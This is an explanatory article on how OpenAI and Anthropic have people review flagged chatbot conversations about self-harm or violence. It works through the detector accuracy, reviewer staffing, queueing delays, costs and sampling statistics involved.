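# Can Human Review Keep Up With Millions of Intimate AI Conversations?

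## How people come to review AI conversations

In human review of AI conversations, a person reads what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other and decides whether to act on it. The reviewers are employees or contractors of the company that runs the chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, mostly for ordinary things, but some write about wanting to die or about a person they mean to hurt, and some describe delusions or an attachment to the chatbot itself. To handle dangerous conversations, OpenAI and Anthropic first use software that scans for possible danger and *flags* a message, a conversation or a whole account. People then read some or all of what was flagged.

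### One conversation, from flag to decision

Suppose a man writes to ChatGPT over several evenings about a former colleague. He starts out angry, and by the fourth evening he asks what time an office car park empties. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes what should happen to a conversation like his.

Automated systems check the conversation first. OpenAI lists classifiers, which sort text into categories, and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a question in steps before answering. It also uses blocklists and hash matching, which recognizes a known file by its digital fingerprint. These systems look at behavior as well as text, which matters here because this man's messages might not look alarming individually. OpenAI notes that a worrying pattern may emerge only over a long conversation or across several.

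If the systems flag him, a trained person reads the exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in his behavior over time. OpenAI uses people at this point because software can detect a signal of concern but miss intent or nuance. The reviewer may dismiss the flag or move it down the queue as low risk. If the man has broken the rules badly enough, OpenAI closes his account and any others he has, and tries to stop him from opening new ones. He can appeal, which adds to the company's review work. A case that looks like serious real-world harm goes to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to judge the overall risk. OpenAI reserves these investigations for a limited subset of cases.

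OpenAI gave no figures in this description, such as the number of reviewers or flags, or the time spent on each case. It also isn't clear that a person sees every flag. The April post suggests so, but in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the help page for one of its safety features, OpenAI writes that reviewers "may" look at a conversation that the software finds worrying. If "may" is accurate, no person reviews some of these conversations, and the company partly controls how much work reviewers have.

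Some steps will need no human reviewer. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would become able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such endings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). An automatic ending does not have to wait for human review, but it also alerts nobody outside the company. OpenAI gave no count of banned or paused accounts, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted, so it is unknown how often the company already takes its existing measures.

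### Who outside the company hears about it

That depends mainly on whom the user may hurt. When users seem to be planning to harm others, a small team reviews their conversations and may refer a case to the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The April 2026 criteria require an imminent and credible risk, but the user need not have discussed the target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. So the man asking about the car park might meet the criteria even if he never spelled out a plan.

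OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or how many conversations they came from. As evidence that referrals help, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One was about a farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo who was accused of using ChatGPT for two months to talk through killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators had less context than OpenAI expects its own reviewers to read.

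OpenAI handles self-harm differently. In August 2025 it wrote that it was not referring such cases to police, out of respect for privacy. A month later it began notifying parents. Under the system described in *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent and a teenager link their accounts, software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, and a small, specially trained team reads what the software flags. If the team sees acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI acknowledged that some alerts would be mistaken but considered that better than sending none. It was still working out when to call emergency services if a life was in imminent danger and no parent answered.

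The link between the accounts is voluntary. A teenager can cut it at any time, although OpenAI then tells the parent, as Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) noted. At launch, parents could expect a notice hours after the flag, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death*. OpenAI has since added more kinds of alerts. In July 2026 it began telling parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence, and in August it said that alerts about eating disorders would follow within weeks, NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reported. If people check those alerts too, each new category gives them more to read.

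Adults got something similar on 7 May 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the Trusted Contact feature. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept the role. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team then reads the exchange. If the reviewers agree that it may be serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes no transcript. OpenAI promises that a trained person will review every notice before it goes out, and aims to finish each review in under an hour. Its help page says that if a user gets no warning, the conversation is not being sent to reviewers through this feature.

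OpenAI announced the one-hour target without giving a record of how often the team meets it or making clear whether the clock starts at the message or at the flag. After that hour, the contact still has to see the notice and act. OpenAI cautions that this person may not be available right away and that the feature is not an emergency service. People who have not named a contact, or who write from a company or university workspace, where the feature is off, still get ChatGPT's own advice to call a helpline or emergency services, but OpenAI does not notify a friend.

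### What is visible of Anthropic's process

Anthropic's review process appears much the same from outside, though the details come largely from police files and the press. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), Brinsa, a company founder who writes about chatbot failures, compares two cases. In one, on a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested him.

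The other case seems to have moved faster. At 5:10 on a Saturday morning, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and shortly after one o'clock the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team read them because of their severity, and Anthropic reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, as *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) also reported, and she faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she described Claude as her diary.

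More than three and a half days passed between the San Francisco messages and the call to the police. An Anthropic spokesperson said the process had worked as intended. It may have, but nobody outside the company knows when the flag appeared, when a person first read it or what the company checked in the meantime. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies cover what the company may do, but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold. OpenAI's and Anthropic's review stages also don't show how Google, Meta and Character.AI review conversations with their own large chatbots.

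### Reading for other purposes

The reviews described so far are meant to help or stop one particular person. Companies also have conversations read for purposes that do not affect that person.

One purpose of review is to measure how the model behaves. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies at least a quarter less often than the older GPT-4o. To get a figure like that, people or software must grade a batch of responses against a standard. Because the figure describes the model, it can be accurate even if the grading happens weeks later and nobody contacts the users.

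Another purpose is training. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked internal documents, reported that people read real ChatGPT prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. OpenAI hired hundreds of contractors for this, according to *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026). Comparing two answers for quality is a different task from deciding that night whether to alert a mother, so these contractors should be counted separately from the "small team" that checks safety notices. We can infer little from their number about how many people are available to review urgent chats.

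### The basic measures

In an invented example, ten of 1,000 conversations are true cases, meaning that the user really is in serious danger or poses one. The *prevalence* is then 1 percent, which is far higher than in real traffic but keeps the arithmetic simple. The software flags fifty of the 1,000 conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 8 | 2 | 10 |
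| Harmless | 42 | 948 | 990 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the detector catches, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone, here 948 of 990, or about 96 percent. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 8 of 50, or 16 percent. Even with 96 percent specificity, 42 of the detector's 50 flags are wrong, because harmless conversations far outnumber true cases. People new to the subject often expect a detector with such high specificity to be right most of the time when it raises a flag.

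*Handling time* is the number of minutes one reviewer spends on a case, including reading the context and recording a decision. *Throughput* is the number of cases a reviewer finishes in a given time. If handling time is six minutes, one reviewer's throughput is ten cases an hour, and the fifty flags take five hours. *Latency* is the time between a worrying message and a person's decision about it. If all fifty messages arrive and are flagged at nine in the evening and one reviewer takes them in order, the first decision comes at 9:06 and the last at two in the morning. Five reviewers working at the same speed would finish at ten, just meeting a one-hour target, but the company would have to pay all five to be on duty at nine.

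Changing one of these quantities affects the others. Suppose the company makes the detector more sensitive, so that it catches nine of the ten true cases instead of eight but raises 100 flags instead of fifty. Precision falls to 9 percent and the reading time doubles to ten hours, and the company finds only one more person. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognize only seven of the original eight cases, the whole process has a sensitivity of 70 percent. However careful they are, they cannot find the two cases that the software never showed them.

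### What keeping up could mean

Whether human review can keep up depends on what reviewers are expected to do. The most literal demand is that they read every conversation, which in the example takes 100 hours of work to find ten people. Reviewers would then no longer miss a case because the software failed to flag it, though they might still overlook one when tired. OpenAI does not claim to have people read every conversation.

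A company that gives up on reading everything can still try to read every serious case in time to matter. It needs a detector that flags all of them, which lengthens the queue, and reviewers who reach them soon enough, which is easier when the queue is short. How soon is soon enough depends on the case. The Brazilian farmer's alleged messages ran over two months, so a day's delay may have made little difference, but an hour may be too long for someone who plans to act tonight. The harshest reporting about OpenAI concerns speed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up.

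A more modest standard would require only that the company know how often its system fails, which it could meet while still missing two people in ten. This is still hard, because the table above shows both columns and a company normally sees only the flagged one. Its reviewers' records contain fifty flags and the cases they confirmed, which is enough to estimate precision. The two missed cases are among the 950 conversations that nobody opened. To estimate how many such cases there are, someone has to read a share of the unflagged conversations, which takes hours and intrudes on users' privacy, or wait for a missed case to surface in a lawsuit or the news.

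OpenAI's 200 referrals also come from flagged cases. The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with data on how effective its safeguards are. As Rijo notes, it has not listed the metrics, so it is unclear whether they will include an estimate of the cases its systems miss.

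## How many reviewers the volume would need

The number of reviewers needed for any kind of review is the total hours of work divided by the hours one reviewer spends reading. ChatGPT is a good example to use because OpenAI has published figures for both its traffic and the users who may be in danger. However, the figures come from different dates, and some are counts of people while others are counts of messages.

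### Users, messages and what counts as personal

OpenAI reported "our collective 1.2B weekly users" in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published after its developer conference in September. That figure may include people who use OpenAI's other products. The company's July count of one billion, reported by CTV News, covered the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work as well as ChatGPT. If only a billion of the 1.2 billion use ChatGPT, every estimate based on the number of users falls by a sixth.

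The message counts are older. A United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, reports that people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025. Maginative's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users—and OpenAI Hits $12B in Revenue* put the total above three billion that August. With 700 million weekly users, the lower figure works out at 25 messages per person per week. At that rate, 1.2 billion people would send 4.3 billion messages a day, and the rate has probably gone up. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, although the sample left out anyone who sent nothing in the 28 days after creating an account. So 2.5 billion messages a day is a cautious starting point.

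How much of this is intimate depends on the definition. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard used software to sort 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts without anyone reading them. UNU notes that 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. A broader category called Expressing, which also includes play, made up 11 percent.

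The 1.9 percent is probably too narrow. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the full chat histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. By the end of the period, roughly a fifth of conversations in each country were expressive. That share can't be assumed to hold for all of ChatGPT, because they recruited through a site for paid online micro-work, counted conversations instead of messages and defined the category somewhat differently. More relevant here, one of the two researchers read 400 expressive conversations in full and rarely found one that was only emotional. Nearly all included a request. One user, for example, listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does, which software that sorts by topic could easily file under health. A company whose reviewers read only the "relationships" messages would miss much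 of what people confide.

### Reading every message

Suppose a reviewer spends 1.2 minutes on each message, enough time to read 300 words at 250 words a minute, including ChatGPT's reply. Suppose also that the reviewer reads for six hours each working day.

2.5 billion messages × 1.2 minutes = 3 billion minutes, or 50 million hours a day

50 million hours ÷ 6 = 8.3 million reviewers on duty every day

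If each reviewer works five days in seven, the total staff comes to 11.7 million reviewers before allowing for holidays and sick leave. With 4.3 billion messages a day, 14.3 million reviewers would have to be on duty each day, not counting those with the day off.

Reading only the 1.9 percent of messages about relationships and personal reflection would take about 158,000 reviewers on duty, and reading the 11 percent that counts as Expressing would take 917,000. Even these reviewers would do the job poorly because they would see single messages, and the man asking about the office car park looked dangerous only across several evenings.

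### Reading only the people in danger

Far fewer people show signs of serious danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of sign were in a given week. The last column applies its percentages to 1.2 billion users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
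| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

The two suicide percentages measure different things. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small measurement differences can change the results considerably, and that its estimates may change materially. For example, if the software wrongly counted one harmless user in a thousand, those mistakes would add 0.1 percentage points, two-thirds of the reported 0.15 percent. OpenAI gave no error rates with its estimates. The percentages are also more than a year old, and people who have joined since may differ from those OpenAI measured. Someone who writes about a plan is also not always about to act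 on it, so treating all 1.8 million as true cases of suicidal danger is a simplification.

This estimate assumes that a perfect detector flags only those 1.8 million people, and that reviewers spend ten minutes on each person and read for thirty hours a week.

1.8 million × 10 minutes = 300,000 hours a week

300,000 ÷ 30 = 10,000 reviewers

Adding the other two groups would raise the total to 24,700 if no user belonged to more than one group. OpenAI says the groups overlap, so the real total would be lower.

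The estimate assumes one review per person per week, however many worrying messages that person sends. This is much less work than reviewing each message separately. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.05 percent is 1.25 million, and separate reviews would send the same person's messages to several reviewers. Reviewers could save more time on people who return, because they could build on a colleague's notes from last week. But we can't work out from a weekly percentage how many of the 1.8 million are the same people each week.

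Ten minutes may be too short, however. At 1.2 minutes a message, a reviewer could read about eight messages in that time, but the average user sends 25 a week. Reading all 25 would take half an hour.

### Why most flags would be wrong

A real detector makes mistakes. Assume that it catches 90 percent of true cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless users (a specificity of 99 percent). Of the 1.2 billion users, 1.8 million are true cases and 1,198.2 million are harmless.

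1.8 million × 0.90 = 1.62 million correct flags

1,198.2 million × 0.01 = 11.98 million false flags

That makes 13.6 million flags a week, of which only 12 percent would be correct. Reviewing all the flags at ten minutes each would take about 75,600 people, who would spend most of their time on users in no danger. The detector would also miss 180,000 true cases a week.

As in the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, harmless cases far outnumber true ones, here by 666 to one. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

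Rarer dangers produce almost as many flags. Psychosis or mania is less than half as common, at 0.07 percent, but the same detector would still raise 12.7 million flags for it, only 6 percent fewer, and precision would drop to 6 percent. A company that adds a rare category to its list of dangers should therefore expect nearly a full category's worth of extra reading, unless the new flags fall on people it has already flagged.

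Making the detector more specific greatly reduces the number of reviewers needed at first. At 99.9 percent specificity, false flags fall to 1.2 million, precision rises to 57 percent and the team shrinks to about 15,700 reviewers. A further tenfold improvement, to 99.99 percent, reduces the team to 9,700. Improvements beyond that would reduce it little, because the 1.62 million correct flags alone need 9,000 reviewers.

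A specificity of 99.9 percent per user is much harder to reach than it sounds if the software checks each message separately. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, a user who sends 25 messages a week has a 97.5 percent chance (0.999^25) of getting through the week without a false flag. That specificity per user would require about 173,000 reviewers. Real mistakes tend to cluster. A novelist working on a murder scene may set off the software twenty times while most users never do, so the true specificity per user would probably be higher than 97.5 percent. But we can't work out how many users a detector will flag if the company advertises only its accuracy per message.

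Plans to kill someone are presumably much rarer than suicidal ones, so a larger share of the flags would be false. OpenAI's 200 or so police referrals in a quarter come to about 15 a week. Suppose ten times as many users, 150 a week, really posed that danger. A detector with 99.99 percent specificity and 90 percent sensitivity would find 135 of them and wrongly flag about 120,000 other people, so reviewers would open about 900 conversations for each real threat. A stricter detector would give reviewers fewer conversations to read but miss more of the 150, a trade-off that OpenAI acknowledges.

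### One minute or one hour per case

Handling time matters as much as the number of flags. If each case takes six times as long, the company needs six times as many people. The table shows the number of reviewers needed for suicidal planning alone, assuming each reads for thirty hours a week.

| Cases to review | 1 minute each | 10 minutes each | 60 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases only (1.8 million) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
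| Flags at 99.9% specificity (2.8 million) | 1,600 | 15,700 | 93,900 |
| Flags at 99% specificity (13.6 million) | 7,600 | 75,600 | 453,400 |

The largest estimate is about 450 times the smallest, although every estimate starts from the same 1.2 billion users. A reviewer can see in a minute that someone is quoting song lyrics, but needs longer to follow a month of conversation, compare it with earlier flags and write down a decision that a mother or a police officer will act on. An average of ten minutes per case could combine many one-minute dismissals with a few very long cases. For example, if five cases in six take one minute and the sixth takes an hour, the average is just under eleven minutes.

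Companies might also want more than one opinion on each flag. OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's replies to users in distress agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. They were rating replies, though, and might agree more or less often about whether a user is in danger. If two people read each flag and a third had to settle a quarter of them, the work would grow by a factor of 2.25, and the number of reviewers needed would rise from 75,600 to about 170,000.

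### Why cases wait

The estimates so far compare the review work that arrives in a week with the hours reviewers have for reading that week. A team large enough to keep up each week can still be far too slow to help someone in danger tonight.

The basic rule for queues is Little's law, named after the operations researcher John Little:

average number of cases in the system = arrival rate × average time a case spends there

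Little's law holds for any queue that is not steadily growing, in whatever order people take the cases. The 13.6 million weekly flags arrive at about 81,000 an hour. For the average flag to get a decision within an hour, no more than 81,000 can be waiting or under review on average. At ten minutes each, 13,500 are under review at any moment, so 13,500 people must be reading around the clock. Each person reads for only 30 of the week's 168 hours, so this requires the same team of 75,600.

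Outsiders could also use the law to check a company's promises. If a company received that many flags and had a steady backlog of one million, its average wait would be about twelve hours, whatever target it had announced.

Flags start to wait before a team reaches full capacity, because they arrive irregularly and some take much longer to review than others. In a team of sixty, a person who works thirty hours a week at ten minutes a case finishes 180 cases a week, and the whole team finishes 10,800. If shifts are spread evenly around the clock, about eleven people are on duty at a time. The next table shows the average wait before anyone opens a case, calculated with a standard queueing model that assumes random arrivals and handling times that vary widely around ten minutes.

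| Share of capacity in use | One reviewer alone | Eleven reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 16 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 27 minutes |

When a small team is working near capacity, cases that happen to arrive close together can make it miss a one-hour target. A team can also meet the target on average while some cases take much longer. A reviewer working alone who wants to finish 95 percent of cases within an hour can accept only about three an hour, half the six that ten-minute cases would seem to allow. Large teams can work much closer to capacity. A hundred people sharing one queue could run at 95 percent of capacity and still open the average case in about a minute.

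But ChatGPT's reviewers could not all share one queue. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. At 99.9 percent specificity, a language with a million users would produce around 2,350 flags a week. Reviewing them would take thirteen people, with two or three on duty at a time, so the queue would be more like the lone reviewer's than the big team's. Machine translation could let some languages share a queue, but it might lose the tone that reviewers need to judge.

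Intimate conversations may need these smaller teams more than other conversations do. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that in India, 89 percent of the conversations in which people asked ChatGPT to do a task were in English, compared with 69 percent of expressive ones. INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, compared the European transparency reports of Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that the companies had very limited moderation capacity in smaller languages.

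Surges are a problem for teams of any size. Suppose the eleven people on duty can finish 66 cases an hour and usually receive 60. One evening, perhaps after news of a celebrity's suicide, 90 arrive every hour for four hours. By the end, 96 cases are waiting, and the newest will wait almost an hour and a half. When arrivals return to normal, the team can clear only six extra cases an hour, so it needs sixteen hours to catch up. Fifteen people would have kept pace, but five of them would be idle on an ordinary evening. A company that wants to keep a one-hour promise during surges has to pay for that idle time.

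A team with too little capacity never catches up. If 15,000 flags arrive each week and a team of sixty reviews 10,800, then 4,200 go unread. After 26 weeks the backlog is 109,200 flags, or about ten weeks of work, so a new flag waits about ten weeks for a decision if reviewers take cases in order. After a year the wait is about twenty weeks. Hiring 24 more people at week 26 would stop the backlog from growing but would not clear it, and new flags would still wait about seven weeks. Clearing that backlog in ten weeks would take 144 reviewers, more than twice the original team.

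Reviewing the newest cases first would hide the problem, because most new flags would get a quick decision while the 28 percent that the team had no time for would stay unread at the bottom of the queue. Sorting by urgency is better if the software can identify urgent cases, and companies have other ways to filter the queue in stages. None of these methods gives reviewers more time to read, so some flags still go unread. The Pulitzer Center's description of a tiny group facing millions of ChatGPT messages suggests this kind of lasting shortage rather than an occasional backlog.

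### Could companies simply hire more people?

Human review could perhaps keep up with flagged conversations, since large moderation teams already exist. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for 189 million monthly users in the European Union in the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The same ratio applied to 1.2 billion users would give about 23,700 moderators. That is more than the 15,700 needed at 99.9 percent specificity, but less than a third of the 75,600 needed at 99 percent. The comparison is loose, since TikTok counts users by the month and its moderators review posts and videos, which may often take only a minute each. TikTok has also cut its moderators for the region by 41 percent since October 2024, when it had 6,354.

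The cost depends heavily on wages. At an assumed $30 per hour of reading, including management, holidays and office space, a ten-minute case costs $5.

| Approach | Cost a year | Cost per user a year |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at 99.9% specificity | $0.7 billion | $0.61 |
| Flags at 99% specificity | $3.5 billion | $2.95 |
| Every message, at 2.5 billion a day | $548 billion | $456 |

At 99 percent specificity, the company pays $42 for each true case that reaches a reviewer. At 99.9 percent, it pays less than $9. Using clinicians at $120 an hour would make all these costs four times as high. Maginative put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at $12 billion to $13 billion in August 2025, when the company had 700 million weekly users. With that revenue, OpenAI could not have paid people to read everything. Reading the flags for suicidal planning would have been a large but possible expense, so cost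 alone is a weak excuse for having thousands too few reviewers.

Even with enough money, a company can't hire and train 15,000 people in a week, and it may struggle to find enough Kazakh or Burmese speakers willing to read about suicide on a night shift. More reviewers also wouldn't help the 180,000 people a week whom the detector missed.

False flags would intrude on users' privacy. At 99 percent specificity, strangers would read the conversations of twelve million harmless people each week. If the mistakes were random, 41 percent of people who used ChatGPT every week would have their chats read by mistake at least once a year. At 99.9 percent specificity, the share would be 5 percent.

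## What a sample of conversations can show

Instead of having people read every flagged conversation, a company can have them read a random sample of conversations, flagged or not. This does little for users in danger, since almost none of their conversations will be picked. But the company can estimate, with much less reading, how common a problem is and how often its software misses it.

### How many readings a rare problem takes

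Suppose reviewers read n messages picked at random, and p is the true share that show some problem. By luck, they will find somewhat more or fewer cases than p would predict. The typical size of this *sampling error* is called the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

An estimate from a random sample of messages falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95 percent of the time. If 1 percent of messages show a problem and reviewers read 10,000 at random, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, so the estimate will probably land between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. Total traffic hardly affects this precision, so 10,000 random messages are as informative for a company that handles a billion a day as for one that handles a million.

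An error of 0.2 points is tolerable when the answer is 1 percent and useless when it is 0.01 percent. For rare problems it makes more sense to ask for an error no larger than some fraction r of the true share. The number of readings is then

n = z²(1 − p) ÷ (p·r²)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The table shows what it takes to get within 10 percent of the true share (r = 0.1), again at 1.2 minutes a message and thirty hours of reading a week. The last three shares are OpenAI's estimates.

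| Messages about | Share | Chance that 10,000 readings contain none | Readings needed | Weeks of work for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | Almost zero | 20,000 | 13 |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 0.7% | 768,000 | 512 |
| Attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 5% | 1.3 million | 853 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 37% | 3.8 million | 2,560 |

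The samples for the three rarer problems each contain about 384 true cases, roughly the number needed to estimate a problem's frequency to within 10 percent. The rarer the problem, the more harmless messages people must read to find those cases. ChatGPT receives about 250,000 messages a day that show signs of psychosis or mania, but a reviewer who spent almost seven weeks reading 10,000 messages would have a 37 percent chance of finding none.

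About fifty people would need a year to do the 3.8 million readings. OpenAI could afford that, but a yearly figure wouldn't help it decide whether last week's update to ChatGPT made things worse. If the company accepts an error of 50 percent, two people can do the reading in a year.

The formula works only if reviewers draw each message separately. Ten messages from one frightened person are closer to one observation than to ten, so reading whole conversations and counting every message gives a less precise estimate than the formula implies. But single messages lack the context that reviewers need. Reviewers can avoid both problems by sampling users and counting each user once, which would take perhaps ten minutes per person.

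### Estimating what the software missed

The example detector for suicidal planning missed 180,000 people in danger each week. Suppose the company tries to estimate that number by having reviewers read the chats of 10,000 random users from the 1.19 billion whom the software did not flag, and the reviewers find nobody in danger.

The detector may still miss people even if a sample turns up no missed cases. If a share p of these users are in danger, the chance of finding none in n readings is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it means that when n readings turn up no cases, the true rate could be as high as 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Here that upper limit is three in 10,000, or about 356,000 missed users a week. The detector caught 1.62 million people, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 82 to 100 percent.

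If 180,000 people had been missed, reading 10,000 conversations would turn up one or two of them on average and none 22 percent of the time, so finding none would not be surprising. If the readers found two, the number missed could still be anywhere from about 29,000 to 857,000, and the sensitivity anywhere from 65 to 98 percent.

Reading the conversations of about 100,000 users would narrow the estimate of sensitivity to between 86 and 95 percent. At ten minutes per user, this would take eleven people a year, while the company would need 75,600 people to read every flag. So a company that reads flags on a large scale can hardly say that estimating how many cases it misses is too expensive. Privacy is a better objection, because reviewers would read the conversations of 100,000 people, of whom only about fifteen would be in danger.

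### When the readers are wrong

We have assumed so far that reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they wrongly flag 0.1 percent of harmless messages, and that they read a million messages to measure something found in 0.01 percent of them. They would flag all 100 true cases, along with about 1,000 harmless messages. The company would then report a prevalence of 0.11 percent, eleven times the true rate. Reading more messages would reduce the sampling error, making the wrong figure look more certain.

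Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has run into the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses a language model to label a sample and estimate each day what share of views went to images and videos that break its rules. When violations are rare, they note, false positives distort the estimate much more than misses do. Labelers who overlook a tenth of the true cases lower the estimate by only a tenth. Dobi and colleagues therefore distrust sudden rises in the measured rate until experts have checked the items that contribute most to them.

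If the company knows its labelers' error rates, it can correct for them:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example of a million readings, this mostly means subtracting the expected false cases from the 1,100 marks. But if the company estimates the false positive rate at 0.09 percent instead of the actual 0.1, it subtracts 900 and reports 200 true cases, double the actual number. At 0.11 percent, it subtracts all 1,100 and reports none. Estimating the rate even that closely would take readings of about 384,000 messages already known to be harmless.

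Someone has to know which sampled conversations are harmless. Pinterest compares its model's labels with its policy experts' judgments and with majority votes by three people, which is reasonable for a written rule about images. But three reviewers can agree and still be wrong about whether a ChatGPT user meant to act on what he wrote, because that is a fact about the user.

Experts disagree even about easier questions. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time when they reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses from conversations that OpenAI had chosen because they were difficult. The clinicians were judging whether a response was desirable, not whether a user was at risk, so the figure can't be used as an error rate in the calculations above.

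Raw agreement also depends on how often the problem under review occurs. Two reviewers who label responses undesirable by tossing a coin will agree 50 percent of the time, so agreement of 71 to 77 percent is a moderate improvement on chance. But two reviewers who each mark one message in a thousand at random will agree 99.8 percent of the time, almost always because neither marked the message. A company that reported 99 percent agreement on random traffic would therefore have given very little evidence that its reviewers can recognize rare problems.

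Broad categories are hard to label too. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked their software's labels on 194 conversations, which one of them labeled without seeing the software's answers. The software caught 78 percent of the expressive conversations, but only 35 percent of those it called expressive were. If those rates held for their whole collection, about 9 percent of the conversations would be expressive, not the "roughly a fifth" they reported. Many of the wrongly labeled conversations mixed a practical request with personal disclosure, and a tired reviewer might mislabel them too.

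One remedy is to have a second person reread the 1,100 marked messages and to count only those that both people mark. This adds almost nothing to the work of reading a million messages. If the two readers' mistakes were independent, about one of the 1,000 false cases would remain. In practice, both may well make the same mistake, such as misreading a grim song lyric. If the second reader repeats a third of the first reader's mistakes, 333 false cases remain alongside the 100 true ones, assuming the second reader recognizes all the true ones. To find cases that the first reader missed, the second person would also have to read the unmarked messages, which doubles the work.

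### Choosing which conversations to read

Most conversations in a random sample are about ordinary topics such as recipes, so reviewers see few risky ones. *Stratified sampling* divides users into groups and reads more conversations from the risky groups. The company then weights each group's results by the group's real size, so the extra reading does not inflate the overall estimate.

Suppose the software gives each of the 1.19 billion unflagged users a risk score, and the 1 percent with the highest scores include 144,000 of the 180,000 people in danger it missed. Reviewers read conversations from 5,000 randomly chosen users in this group and 5,000 from the rest. In the first group they should find about 60 people in danger, which would let them estimate that the software missed between roughly 108,000 and 180,000 people in that group. If they had chosen the 10,000 users at random from all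 1.19 billion, they would have found only one or two people in danger.

Reviewers will probably find nobody in the other 5,000 readings. By the rule of three, that group could still include up to 705,000 missed people, about twice the earlier limit, because reviewers read fewer conversations from it. Stratified sampling is therefore good for measuring near misses but poor for ruling out a kind of danger that the software does not recognize at all, such as suicidal talk in unfamiliar slang.

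Pinterest uses a finer version called *importance sampling*. Each item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and is never zero. Pinterest then weights each item found to break the rules in inverse proportion to that chance, so an item with a tenth of the average chance counts ten times as much as an item with the average chance.

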